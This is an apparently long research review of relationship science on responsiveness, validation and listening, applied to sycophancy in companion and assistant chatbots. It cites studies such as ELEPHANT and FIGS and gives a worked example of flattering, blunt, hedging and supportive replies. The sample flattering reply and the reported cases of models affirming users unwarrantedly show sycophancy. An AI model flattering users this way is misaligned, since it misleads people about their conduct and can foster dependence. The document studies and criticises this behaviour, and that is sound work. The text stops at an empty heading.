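# Responsiveness Without Flattery in Companion AI: What Relationship Science Suggests

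## What do responsiveness and sycophancy mean?

Perceived partner responsiveness is a person's belief that someone close to them understands them, values them and cares about their welfare. Alonso-Ferres, Valor-Segura and Williamson (2025), in *Spanish adaptation of the perceived responsiveness and insensitivity scale*, call it "a centrally important construct in relationship science" and link higher levels of it to better relationships. Sycophancy, in AI research, is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its users when this is not warranted. Both concepts apply to chatbots because people now talk to them about breakups, quarrels and loneliness, and a chatbot that takes a user's side can leave that user feeling understood. Developers also train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Whether a chatbot can make users feel understood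 without unwarranted agreement depends first on how the two terms are defined.

### How closeness develops

Responsiveness entered relationship science through a theory of intimacy that the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988. Other models of the time equated intimacy with self-disclosure, holding that the more two people tell each other, the closer they are. Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, recalls that he and Shaver meant their model partly as an antidote to this view. Disclosure can backfire if the moment is wrong, or if the listener doesn't want to hear it or later uses it against the speaker.

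*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) describes the steps of an exchange in Reis and Shaver's model. First, one person discloses a revealing fact, thought or feeling. Feelings should matter more than facts, because they let the listener support something near the core of who the speaker is. The listener then responds with words, gestures or a disclosure of their own, and the speaker interprets that response. If the speaker reads it as understanding, validating and caring, the exchange feels intimate, and over many such exchanges the relationship comes to feel close. If the speaker reads it as bored or disparaging, closeness does not follow, even if the listener meant well. Reis and Shaver put more weight on the speaker's interpretation than on the disclosure or the actual response.

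Laurenceau and colleagues tested the sequence with diaries. In their first study, 69 students filled in a form after every interaction of ten minutes or more for a week, rating how much each person had disclosed, how accepted they had felt and how intimate the interaction had been. More disclosure by either person was associated with greater intimacy, and feeling accepted partly accounted for that link. A second, two-week study with a broader measure of responsiveness supported the same model, and in it disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. However, each participant supplied all the ratings for their own interactions, so a good mood could have raised them all.

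### Understanding, validation and caring

In 2004 Reis, Margaret Clark and John Holmes widened the idea from the single conversation to a standing belief about a relationship. Reis summarises this as people's belief that their partners are "cognizant of, sensitive to, and behaviorally supportive of the self". The self here means what matters most to a person. For example, Reis suggests that a partner's admiration for someone's passion for sushi probably counts for less than esteem for their commitment to raising children with a strong social conscience. A "partner" need not be a spouse, and Stanton, Slatcher and Reis (2019), in *Relationships, Health, and Well-Being*, apply the concept to parents, friends and lovers.

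The belief has three parts:

- Understanding: the partner accurately grasps the person's needs, feelings and situation.
- Validation: the partner conveys that the person's feelings or outlook make sense and deserve respect.
- Caring: the partner shows affection and concern, and will help when the person needs it.

Validation is the hardest component of responsiveness to define. Reis describes it as the feeling that partners see value and meaning in one's attributes and aspirations. For Laurenceau and colleagues, it is confirming that the speaker is an accepted and valued individual. Visserman, Muise and colleagues (2022), in *Lightening the Load*, describe it as respect or appreciation for a person's view of themselves. Arican-Dinc and Gable (2023), in *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions*, refer to a response that "validated their position", which comes closer to meaning agreement.

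Endorsement, a separate act, means saying that a person's claim is true or their action was right. Someone can tell a friend that her fear of flying makes sense, given the turbulence on her last trip, without agreeing that her next flight will crash.

The questionnaires mostly reflect this difference. The scale in *PRI Handout* (Crasta, Rogge and colleagues, 2025) has eight items on responsiveness and eight on insensitivity, each rated from 0 to 5. People rate whether a partner "tried to see where I was coming from", "took my concerns seriously" or "really got my point of view". No item measures whether the partner agreed. Two insensitivity items come closest, one about a partner who did not accept the person's feelings and concerns and one about a partner who ignored their side of the story. In principle, a partner can therefore score well after telling someone they are wrong, though it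 takes experiments to find out whether people actually give such partners high scores.

### Perceived and enacted responsiveness

Enacted responsiveness is what a partner says and does to show understanding, validation and care. It can differ from what the other person perceives. Reis reviews research in which the belief that support is available predicts well-being better than objective records of support do. In his research with Cheryl Carmichael on married couples, one spouse's positive regard added to the other's happiness only to the extent that the other felt it. Insecurity can also lead some people to overlook or dismiss a partner's warmth.

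People can also overestimate how responsive a partner is. In *Deeds matter. Daily enacted responsiveness and intimacy in couples' daily lives*, Debrot, Cook and colleagues had both members of 102 young couples answer questions on palm-top computers four times a day for a week. They counted affectionate touch and kind gestures, such as a thoughtful text message, as enacted responsiveness. When one partner reported more of these, the other perceived more responsiveness, so the perception had a real basis. But people who had been responsive themselves also saw more responsiveness in their partner, even after the analysis accounted for what the partner reported doing. Debrot and colleagues interpret this as projection.

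They also cite research on social support in which help that recipients never noticed did the most for their mood, so perceiving more support is not always better.

Enacted responsiveness is unusually easy to inspect in a chatbot because the whole reply is on the screen. An outsider can check whether the reply addresses what the user said and whether its advice serves the user. A user's report of feeling understood is good evidence of how the user perceived the reply, but much weaker evidence of whether the reply was responsive.

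### Sycophancy and social sycophancy

Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would go along with a factual error, such as a user's remark that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that such tests miss the more consequential cases, and they found measurable effects on users' judgement in their experiments. They use the term social sycophancy for affirming users' actions, perspective and self-image, which becomes a fault when the affirmation is unwarranted.

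Their example shows why counting agreements is not enough. A user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model answers, "You did what's right for you". The model has contradicted the user. On a test that looks only for agreement with stated claims, the reply would pass as independent-minded. Yet, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put it in the preprint of the same article, such a reply gives users what they implicitly want to hear. (If the user really did nothing wrong, it may simply be true. The words alone do not settle it.)

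In a companion paper, *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) base a theory of the idea on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image a person tries to maintain in company. They define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face to excess. Positive face is the wish for affirmation, which a model can overdo with praise. Negative face is the wish for autonomy and freedom from imposition, which a model can overprotect by leaving things unsaid. One user in their data had taken some bad falls on a longboard, had nearly been hit by a car, and wanted to know how to become more fearless. OpenAI's GPT-4o offered strategies for building confidence, while a human adviser answered that the fear was normal and worth keeping. The model's reply contained no false statement or obvious flattery, but it should have questioned the premise that the user ought to be more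 fearless.

ELEPHANT, the test that grew out of this work, now has four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026). Indirectness means softening criticism or guidance. Framing means accepting the user's description of the situation, as with the longboarder. Moral sycophancy means siding with the user in a conflict, whichever party the user is.

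The first of the four is a problem because ELEPHANT's definition of "validation" covers affirming the user's perspective or behaviour, which includes endorsing it. Many AI papers use the word this way, including the 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues. The 2025 version of ELEPHANT also counted reassurance and empathy without critique. One of its examples of sycophancy is GPT-4o's reply to a user who asks how to stop overthinking when people do not text back. The reply calls the anxiety "completely understandable", which a relationship scientist would consider validation without endorsement. Cheng and colleagues count such replies because comfort without any challenge may encourage people to depend on the comforter, but that is a concern about the missing challenge rather than the empathy.

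Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, make this objection and use two separate scales. One measures whether a model's judgements follow the evidence. The other measures whether it acknowledges what the user shared, represents it accurately and leaves the user's decisions to the user. They give the example of a flat-earther whose peers have just humiliated him. A model that agrees with him to soothe him is sycophantic, while one that lectures him on physics and ignores the humiliation falls into what they call the paternalism trap. A good reply maintains that the Earth is round and responds kindly to his humiliation. Using two scales fits the relationship research much better, since on a single scale more warmth would necessarily mean less honesty.

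### Companion models and assistant models

A companion model is a chatbot that its maker offers mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. An assistant model is a general-purpose chatbot that people use for tasks such as coding and finding recipes, but also consult about their personal lives. Companion models mainly offer users the feeling of being cared for, so it is easy to see why they might flatter them.

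Even so, a report that left out assistants would miss much of the relevant behaviour. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers report having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of with people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from one. They tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others for sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* notes that developers commonly tune the consumer versions of assistants for warmth and rapport, which also blurs the line between assistants and companions. However, findings about one may not apply to the other, because someone who asks an assistant a single question about a quarrel has not formed an attachment to it over months.

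### A missed birthday dinner

Suppose a user types: "I was wiped out, so I skipped my sister's birthday dinner. Now she's hurt and being dramatic about it." A model could reply in at least four ways.

- Flattering: "You were wiped out, and of course you wanted a night in. Protecting your energy like that shows real self-respect. You did nothing wrong, and she's being dramatic. Look after yourself tonight."
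- Blunt: "You skipped your sister's birthday because you were tired. That was selfish, and calling her dramatic makes it worse. Apologise."
- Vaguely hedging: "That sounds like a tricky situation. Family can be complicated, and people see these things differently. You could perhaps try talking to her at some point, if that feels right for you."
- Supportively disagreeing: "You were wiped out, and wanting a night in makes sense. I don't think she's being dramatic, though. It was her birthday, and she may have felt that she didn't matter to you. If you'd like to mend things, ring her and say you're sorry you missed it. I can help you work out what to say."

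| Reply | Understanding | Validation | Caring | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "You were wiped out" | "of course you wanted a night in" | "Look after yourself tonight" | "shows real self-respect"; "You did nothing wrong"; "she's being dramatic" |
| Blunt | "because you were tired" (the fact, without the feeling) | None | None in the wording, though the advice may help | None |
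| Vaguely hedging | "a tricky situation" (would fit any quarrel) | None | "if that feels right for you" (closer to politeness) | None stated, but "dramatic" goes unchallenged |
| Supportively disagreeing | "You were wiped out" | "wanting a night in makes sense" | "If you'd like to mend things"; the offer of help | None; it rejects "dramatic" and gives a reason |

The flattering and supportive replies are nearly identical in the first three columns. Both acknowledge the exhaustion and treat the wish to stay in as reasonable. Only the flattering reply also approves of skipping the dinner and judges the sister. The difference is small in practice, because a user who wants permission may take "wanting a night in makes sense" as permission, and in the intimacy model, the user's interpretation is what matters.

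A blunt reply can also be inaccurate. One evening is little evidence for calling someone "selfish", and Pulipaka and colleagues require blame, as well as praise, to match the available grounds. The hedging reply looks neutral but protects the user's negative face. Cheng and colleagues note in their preprint that suggestions offered without pushback can act as implicit affirmation, and this user could leave the chat still thinking the sister is dramatic.

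Different facts would change the labels. If the user had been recovering from surgery and had warned her sister a week ahead, and the sister had since rung every relative to complain, then agreeing that the sister was overreacting might be fair rather than sycophantic. The model has only one side of the story, so it often cannot tell whether agreement is fair. Having the sister describe the same evening to the same model would test for sycophancy without requiring a judgment about who was right. If the user gets "you did nothing wrong" and the sister gets "you have every right to be furious with them", the model is siding with whoever is typing.

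## Does feeling understood depend on being agreed with?

In the example of the missed birthday dinner, the supportive reply treated the wish for a night in as reasonable but rejected the word "dramatic". This is possible in principle because validation does not require endorsement, but the person who receives the reply may notice the disagreement and conclude that the model has not understood her. If most people react that way, a chatbot cannot make its users feel understood without agreeing with them.

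### Validation in therapy

Some therapists have worked with this distinction for decades. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy for chronically suicidal patients, many of whom took a constant push for change as proof that nobody grasped how bad things were. Acceptance alone, on the other hand, left their problems in place. Her treatment therefore combines work on change with validation, which she divided into six levels. A therapist talking to the user who skipped the dinner might go through them like this:

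1. Paying close attention, without deciding in advance what she means.
2. Reflecting back accurately: "You were worn out, and now she's hurt."
3. Voicing what she has left unsaid: "I wonder if you feel a bit guilty too."
4. Making sense of her reaction through her history: "Your family always treated tiredness as an excuse, so this must sound like the old accusation."
5. Making sense of it through her present situation: "After a week like yours, most people would want to stay in."
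6. "Radical genuineness", or treating her as an equal who can cope with a straight answer.

None of the six levels requires the therapist to approve of skipping the dinner. At the fourth level, a therapist can explain where a behaviour came from while working to stop it. For example, a patient who learned as a child that only outbursts got attention may still shout at her husband. Her history makes the shouting understandable, but it doesn't make it a good idea. At the sixth level, contradicting a patient can itself be validating, because softening everything would treat her as fragile.

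Validation and endorsement are hardest to separate at the fifth level, because calling an action reasonable in the circumstances comes close to endorsing it. The same problem is harder to notice with feelings, many of which rest on beliefs. If the user is annoyed because she thinks her sister is faking it, "your annoyance makes sense" may confirm the belief along with the feeling. A more careful reply would be "if it looked to you like she was faking it, I can see why you were annoyed", but that is clumsier, and a tired reader may miss the "if".

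Clinical practice makes it plausible that trained people can validate someone without endorsing their views. But therapy patients have usually agreed to work on change, and they have months to get used to a therapist who challenges them. Someone who types a complaint into a chatbot late at night hasn't made that agreement.

### Why feeling valued might make people less defensive

Feeling understood may also make disagreement easier to take. In 2018 Reis, Karisa Lee, Stephanie O'Keefe and Margaret Clark tested whether it raises intellectual humility, the readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge and abilities. *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, Reis's article in Science Trends, describes three experiments that varied perceived partner responsiveness in one of two ways. Some participants wrote about a time when someone close to them had been responsive, while others wrote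 about an unresponsive partner. In the subtler method, the researchers asked for either two or ten kind things that a partner had done in the past week. Most people can think of two, but thinking of ten is so hard that they start to wonder whether something is missing from the relationship.

In three experiments, people who felt more valued inflated themselves less. Students rated themselves more modestly against the average student on 23 traits, such as "athletic" and "faithful". Adults claimed a smaller share of the responsibility for 26 household chores. In the third experiment, participants saw the answers to 13 trivia questions, such as how many singles the Beatles issued, and then said what they would have guessed. Those who felt more valued were less inclined to think they had known the answers all along. In a two-week diary study, students described themselves as more open to opinions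 that contradicted their own on days when they felt more understood and appreciated.

A comparison of responsive and unresponsive partners can't show which of them produced the difference. People may boast more when they feel neglected, rather than less when they feel valued. Itzchakov and Reis (2021), in *Perceived Responsiveness Increases Tolerance of Attitude Ambivalence*, addressed this by including a neutral group. They ran four laboratory experiments and a diary study on whether responsiveness helps people hold mixed views of a topic without discomfort. In one experiment, described in the University of Haifa's *Feeling Supported and Loved Helps a Person Be More Open-Minded*, participants read about genetically modified food, took a side for or against it and wrote a short essay defending their position. They then listed two kind things, listed ten, or described a colleague's cubicle.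 Those who listed two reported more mixed attitudes than the other groups and were more willing to explore the opposing side. In a follow-up experiment, those who listed two were also less certain that their own view was correct, although their mood was no better than that of people who had struggled to list ten.

Itzchakov, Reis and Rios applied the idea to prejudice in *Perceiving others as responsive lessens prejudice* (2024), using five studies with 3,362 participants. Perceived responsiveness made attitudes towards the social groups studied more favourable, even among people who were certain of their views. In the last study, they added a group who recalled a merely pleasant interaction, to check whether any good memory would have the same effect.

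Caprariello and Reis (2011), in *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Minimizes Defensive Reactions to Failure*, studied how people cope with failure. In their first experiment, 83 students each named an acquaintance and a person who "esteems you, shortcomings and all". They then took a word-puzzle test that they believed measured intelligence, and the experimenters told them all that they had scored in the 28th percentile. A computer then flashed the responsive person's name, the acquaintance's name or a nonsense string for 35 milliseconds, too briefly to read, and the students had to pick out words that had appeared in the test. After the responsive person's name, they recognised words from the hard puzzles, which they had nearly all failed, about 130 milliseconds faster than words from the easy ones. In the other two groups, the gap was under 60 milliseconds and not statistically significant.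 Caprariello and Reis take this to mean that students shown the responsive person's name had kept the failure in mind instead of pushing it away.

In the second experiment, 135 students spent 15 minutes writing about a responsive partner, a familiar friend, an acquaintance or an organisational tool such as a daily planner. They then learned that they would have to count backwards aloud on camera, and ticked any of 14 circumstances, such as a hangover, that might spoil their performance. Students who had written about acquaintances ticked more excuses in advance the more threatening the task seemed, but those who had written about responsive partners did not.

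These two experiments are weaker evidence than the others. The samples were small, and subliminal priming often fails to replicate. In the second experiment, the students had known their responsive partners for almost ten years on average, compared with about two years for the friends and acquaintances. Ratings of responsiveness and positive feeling in the students' writing were also so closely correlated that Caprariello and Reis combined them. The effect may therefore have come from thinking of people they loved rather than from responsiveness itself.

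The researchers propose much the same mechanism for all these effects. Criticism, failure and contrary evidence make people wonder whether others will still accept them, and people who are busy protecting their standing have less attention for the merits of the point. A reminder that someone values them eases that worry, at least for a while. Caprariello and Reis imagine the thought "Failure is unacceptable because I need people to like me" giving way to "I wonder what I did wrong". Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro propose a similar sequence for conversation in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*. A good listener lowers the speaker's social anxiety, and the speaker then thinks less defensively and notices contradictions in their own views.

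Other findings fit this account. In *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility*, a study of 498 participants, Davis, Lemay and colleagues (2025) found that the same person can be humbler in one relationship than in another. They connect this to respect, care and safety. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early attempts to teach humility by pointing out people's limitations seemed to backfire. More recent work suggests that people can face their mistakes if they also have a chance to affirm that being wrong is acceptable.

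In this account, people feel secure when they are valued, and they don't need to be told they are right. If so, someone could disagree with them and still be supportive. However, none of the experiments on recalled partners varied whether the partner agreed, and someone asked to recall a responsive friend may well pick a time when the friend took their side. The experiment on genetically modified food comes closer to separating feeling valued from being agreed with. The kind acts had nothing to do with the topic, so participants grew more open without anyone agreeing with them about it. In the diary study, people reported every three days on a conflict with a colleague, and they were more open-minded when that colleague seemed more supportive and attentive, but the colleague may also have started to give way.

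### Listening to someone and still disagreeing

Amie Gordon and Serena Chen reported in 2016 that conflict did less damage to people's satisfaction with a romantic relationship when they felt that their partner understood their thoughts and point of view. Couples in conflict disagree about something, so it must be possible to feel understood without agreeing on everything. But people may also remember a partner who eventually agreed with them as one who understood, and this is hard to rule out in a study of couples' own quarrels.

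Experimenters can control the disagreement by providing the listener. Much of this research is on high-quality listening, which means paying attention, understanding what the speaker means and showing them goodwill. It is similar to enacted responsiveness but narrower. Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Listening Across the Divide* that a hug or a thoughtful meal after a hard day can also make someone feel cared for, without any conversation.

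Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to Understand*, ran four experiments in which the listener disagreed with the speaker. The first used videos, and the other three used live conversations on Zoom. In one of these, 170 Israeli students talked for ten minutes about returning undocumented migrants to Sudan with a research assistant who they knew disagreed with them. In half the conversations, the assistant kept steady eye contact, showed interest and summarized the student's position to check their understanding. In the other half, the assistant gave little feedback and appeared distracted at least once. The students rated the attentive assistants 8.39 out of 9 for listening and the less attentive ones 6.84, so speakers can give a near-perfect rating to a listener they know disagrees with them.

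Good listening also shifted opinions. When 195 students discussed COVID-19 vaccination cards, the views of those with a good listener moved about a third of a point towards the middle of a nine-point scale, while the views of those with a mediocre listener did not move. Statistical analysis supported the idea that students first felt more connected and then reflected more openly, but the researchers measured both after the conversation and manipulated neither.

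In these conversations, the listeners let the speaker know that they disagreed but offered no counterarguments. Supportive disagreement is more demanding because it includes explaining why one disagrees.

Some speakers may also not have fully registered the disagreement. In the conversations about Sudan, speakers with a good listener rated the listener's view as more similar to their own than other speakers did (2.46 against 1.73 on a five-point scale). Both averages are below the midpoint, so most people still saw a difference. In the vaccination study, the perceived similarity seemed to reflect changes in the speakers' own opinions. But in the last experiment, 241 students discussed universal basic income with someone they believed was a fellow participant, and those with a good listener were also more likely to think they had changed the listener's mind. Apparently some people take good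 listening as a sign that the other person is starting to agree with them.

Research on "conversational receptiveness", wording that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views, has a similar problem. Michael Yeomans and colleagues (2020) used people's ratings of written messages to identify which features make a writer who disagrees seem receptive. Acknowledging the other person's point, hedging one's own claims, using positive rather than negative phrasing, and pointing out areas of agreement all help. Pointing out real common ground is honest, but it means that part of the success of receptive language may be due to agreement. A model that overused this style could also hedge so much that it no longer expressed its disagreement.

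### When people mistake agreement for listening

*Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) poses the most serious challenge to separating validation from endorsement. The researchers suspected that people judge how well someone has listened partly by whether that person agrees with them. To keep the listening identical, they revealed the listener's opinion only after the conversation ended. Across 11 studies with 3,396 adults, speakers consistently rated listeners who disagreed with them as worse listeners. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how likeable the listener seemed.

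In the first study in *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024), students gave their views on a campus topic over a video call to an actor who nodded, made eye contact and occasionally said something like "makes sense". Afterwards they saw a form the listener had supposedly filled in. Every version said that the listener had understood the student and thought them considerate in their reasoning. Only the listener's stated opinion differed, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and this changed how attentive the students thought the listener had been.

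In a later study, participants recorded their thoughts on a political or social topic and got feedback from a supposed reviewer. They rated reviewers who agreed but had clearly not paid close attention as better listeners than reviewers who had paid attention but disagreed. This result is uncomfortable for chatbot designers because users could rate a careless reply that takes their side above a careful one that does not.

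Ren and Schaumberg attribute the effect to people's confidence in their own views. Speakers who believe their case is plainly right expect anyone who understood it to be persuaded, so they infer that a listener who still disagrees cannot have been following. This inference has some basis, since people who disagree often have stopped listening, and someone who has missed a crucial fact will often reach the wrong conclusion. But it is a mistake to treat disagreement as strong evidence of inattention when the listener's behaviour shows that they were paying attention.

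The one exception was when listeners showed respect for the speaker's perspective and explained in general terms why they disagreed. Speakers thought these listeners had listened well, but also took the approach as a sign of partial agreement. Ren and Schaumberg conclude that it may be "prohibitively difficult" to convey disagreement and good listening at once.

That goes somewhat further than their results. Young reports that participants in the first study generally thought the listeners had listened well, and that disagreement lowered their ratings but left them good. The listeners in that study also had little opportunity to show what they had understood. Someone who is daydreaming can nod or say "makes sense", but it is much harder to give an accurate summary without listening.

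The result also makes the questionnaires that relationship science depends on harder to interpret. Some definitions of perceived partner responsiveness include something close to agreement. For example, *What Does It Mean to Be Responsive to a Partner's Sexual Needs?* defines the concept partly as perceiving a partner as "validating one's abilities and opinions". A respondent could take "validating" to mean either respecting their opinions or sharing them. The word "accepted", used in the first diary study by Laurenceau and colleagues, is similarly ambiguous, because a person may feel accepted when a friend approves of what they did.

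Better wording of questionnaire items would not fully separate feeling understood from being agreed with. Items such as "really got my point of view", from the scale by Crasta and colleagues, don't mention agreement, but if people infer understanding from agreement, a flattering partner will still score higher on them. High scores therefore show that someone felt understood, but not how much of that feeling came from agreement. To find out, researchers have to vary agreement and responsiveness separately, or at least ask people how much they thought their partner agreed. Any questionnaire that asks users whether a chatbot understood them will have the same problem.

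### Varying listening and agreement separately

Most of the studies discussed so far cannot separate understanding from agreement. The experiments on recalled partners and the research on couples do not control whether the partner agrees. Itzchakov and colleagues hold disagreement constant and vary the listening, so their results show that listening matters when people disagree, but not how much the disagreement itself reduces feeling understood. Ren and Schaumberg mostly hold listening constant and vary the disagreement. Saluk and colleagues vary both in a single experiment.

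In that experiment, 492 people recalled a conversation with a colleague. The researchers randomly assigned each person to recall an agreement or a disagreement, and a colleague who had listened either very well or moderately well. Participants then rated the colleague's listening and their own feelings from 1 to 9.

| Recalled conversation | Perceived listening | Positive feelings |
|---|---|---|
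| Agreement, high-quality listening | 8.00 | 7.06 |
| Disagreement, high-quality listening | 6.80 | 5.75 |
| Agreement, moderate listening | 5.12 | 4.73 |
| Disagreement, moderate listening | 3.80 | 3.34 |

Listening made a larger difference than agreement, at nearly three points on the first measure compared with about one and a quarter. People who recalled good listening from someone who disagreed also felt better than those who recalled moderate listening from someone who agreed. The only exception was that they did not feel significantly freer to be themselves.

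Saluk and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the two middle rows, which shows that a person can feel well heard by someone who disagrees, and better heard than by someone who agrees but listens poorly. But how much listening matters relative to agreement depends on how poor the poorer listening was. A chatbot can produce an attentive reply just as easily whether it agrees or disagrees, so the top two rows are the closer parallel. In those rows, scores on both measures were more than a point higher when the listener agreed. The listening ratings in the second row were also about twice as spread out as those in the first. Some people seem to have felt fully heard by a colleague who disagreed, and others hardly at all.

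Colleagues probably do listen worse during real disagreements, so the gap in recalled conversations may partly reflect their behaviour and not just a bias in how people judge it. Saluk and colleagues therefore also ran live conversations, in which 205 students discussed a policy on student employment with a trained listener. In one group, the listener reflected the student's view, then disagreed and invited the student to continue. In the other two, the listener was neutral and reflected nothing back, briefly agreeing in one group and disagreeing in the other. The attentive listeners who disagreed scored 8.61 for listening. The neutral listeners scored 7.57 when they disagreed and 7.41 when they agreed, and the difference between those two scores could be due to chance.

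Agreeing therefore did not help the listeners in this study, which is hard to reconcile with Ren and Schaumberg's results. Saluk and colleagues suggest that the students may not have cared enough about the topic for agreement to matter. If so, disagreeing should do more harm when someone has just described a breakup or a family quarrel. The study also did not include attentive listeners who agreed, so it cannot show whether agreement would have added anything to good listening.

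To study disagreements that mattered more, the researchers asked 253 people to recall one with a colleague, one with a friend and one with a relative. The examples included household chores, a baby's name and a friend's return to an abusive partner. People felt better about the conversations in which they thought the other person had listened well, and this held at most levels of disagreement. But they tended to report worse listening when the disagreement was stronger (a correlation of −0.35 across each person's three conversations). Because these are again memories, we can't tell whether the listening was worse or only seemed so.

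Together, these experiments suggest that validation and endorsement are partly separable. People can feel understood by somewho disagrees with them, especially if that person first shows that they understood what was said. Agreement still often adds to the feeling, and some people will treat its absence as a failure to listen. Saluk and colleagues caution that most of their evidence comes from people who barely knew each other, and that agreement may matter more in a lasting relationship. A couple deciding whether to move to another city eventually have to agree, however well they listen to each other. A chatbot and its user have no such joint decision to make, though the user may still want the chatbot to take their side.

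## Do people want to be seen accurately or favourably?

Someone who wants a chatbot to take their side wants it to think well of them. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much people want this from others. According to self-enhancement theory, people want others to see them favourably, while according to self-verification theory, they want others to see them as they see themselves, faults included. These two desires conflict in people who have a low opinion of themselves.

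In most of this research, "accurate" means that a partner's opinion of someone matches that person's opinion of themselves, because nobody has an objective measure of how kind or lazy a person is. If a husband thinks he is stupid and his wife agrees, her opinion counts as accurate even if he is clever.

### Why people might want praise or confirmation

The idea of self-enhancement goes back at least to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1937 of a vital need to view oneself positively. Plenty of evidence supports it. People take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. They expect a better future for themselves than for the average person and feel better after praise than after criticism. Some theorists add that flattering beliefs about oneself are useful because they protect self-esteem against bad news.

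William Swann proposed self-verification theory in 1983. He argues that children work out who they are from how others treat them. Once their self-views are firm, he says, they use them to predict how people will behave and to decide how to act. Having those views confirmed therefore reassures people that they understand their world. It also helps prevent misplaced expectations. If a disorganised man's wife thinks he is a brilliant planner, she may put him in charge of the family's finances and be disappointed.

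Both theories predict that people who think well of themselves will like praise. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, estimate that such people make up roughly 70% of an ordinary sample. They point out that many studies cited as proof of self-enhancement never measured what participants thought of themselves, so the participants may have wanted confirmation of a good opinion they already held. The theories' predictions differ only for people with negative self-views, or people who are praised well beyond their own good opinion of themselves.

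*Embracing the Bitter "Truth"* found that husbands and wives with a low opinion of themselves were more committed to the marriage if their spouse also had a low opinion of them than if their spouse admired them.

### Marriage and dating

In 1994, Swann, Chris De La Ronde and Gregory Hixon compared married and dating couples, 176 in all. Both partners rated themselves and each other on qualities such as intelligence, and then rated their relationship. Married people were most intimate with spouses who saw them as they saw themselves, while dating people were most intimate with partners who saw them favourably, whatever they thought of themselves. Even married people with positive self-views felt less close to a spouse whose opinion of them was extremely high.

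The usual explanation is that dating is a trial period. A girlfriend who thinks little of her boyfriend may be about to leave him, so her low opinion is alarming even if he shares it. A wife has already committed, so her awareness of his weak points can feel like evidence that she knows him.

The comparison can't establish this by itself, because the married and dating couples were different people, and closeness may lead spouses to learn each other's self-views rather than the other way round. But Lorne Campbell, Sandra Lackenbauer and Amy Muise found a similar pattern in a 2006 experiment on couples. The longer the partners had been together, the more they wanted feedback that matched their self-views, including negative ones.

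### Quick reactions and second thoughts

Time also matters within a single decision. In 1990 Swann, Hixon, Alan Stein-Seroussi and Daniel Gilbert asked people to choose between an evaluator who had described them favourably and one who had described them unfavourably. According to Ashokkumar and Swann's *The Saboteur Within*, people who had to choose quickly picked the favourable evaluator regardless of how they saw themselves. With time to think, those with negative self-views picked the unfavourable one.

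The researchers also distracted some participants by having them rehearse a phone number while they chose a partner. When distracted, even people with negative self-views preferred the flattering partner. Hixon and Swann (1993) explain that people need access to their self-concept before they can choose someone who sees them the same way. Recognising praise takes almost no effort, but checking whether it is true means recalling what one thinks of oneself and comparing the two, which a hurried or distracted person may not do.

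In a later study, participants thought aloud into a tape recorder while choosing between a favourable and a critical evaluator. People with negative self-views were drawn to the favourable evaluation at first, but then began to doubt it and tended to choose the critic. One liked the favourable evaluation but added, "I am not sure that it is, ah, correct", and felt that the critical evaluator "seems to know more about me".

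The experiments were small (one of the 1990 experiments had 51 participants), and choosing which stranger to meet is an unusual task. Still, other research also separates immediate responses from considered ones. In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) gave people favourable or unfavourable feedback and measured their feelings and their opinions of it. People felt better after favourable feedback (self-enhancement), but judged feedback more accurate when it matched their view of themselves (self-verification). Someone can therefore enjoy a compliment and also conclude that the person who gave it doesn't understand them. This matters for perceived partner responsiveness, which includes feeling understood.

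### What the studies show together

Kwang and Swann combined the studies that had measured self-views and could test both motives. They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship. Self-enhancement means that people responded better to positive evaluations overall, while self-verification means that their response depended on whether the evaluation fitted their self-view. Self-verification can appear even if nobody prefers criticism, because people with low opinions of themselves may like praise less than other people do.

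| Outcome | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about feedback, such as whether it is accurate | 38 | .18 | .30 |
| Feelings about feedback | 25 | .29 | .13 |
| Seeking feedback | 19 | .22 | .25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | .05 | .19 |

The first two rows match the 1987 experiment. In the third, self-verification and self-enhancement are about equal overall, but which was stronger depended on the task. Self-verification was stronger when people had to pick which feedback to see (.32 against .18), while self-enhancement was stronger when they only rated how much they would like to see each piece (.41 against .27).

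In relationships, the balance between wanting to be seen accurately and wanting to be seen favourably depended on the risk of rejection. Kwang and Swann classed as high-risk all the dating studies, along with marriage studies that asked about a person's overall worth or about qualities central to the relationship, such as warmth. A husband who agrees that his wife is cold and thoughtless is telling her that he is unhappy with her, but he can agree that she can't sing without telling her that. In a laboratory study that they left out of the averages, people with negative self-views lost their usual interest in hearing from critics when participants expected an unfavourable evaluator to reject them.

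This makes good sense of a confusing literature, but the last row rests on only five studies and fewer than 900 people. Kwang and Swann also decided which studies belonged in which row, and Swann founded one of the two theories. The results are strong evidence against the idea that people always prefer praise, but much weaker evidence for any exact rule about when they don't.

### The case for positive illusions

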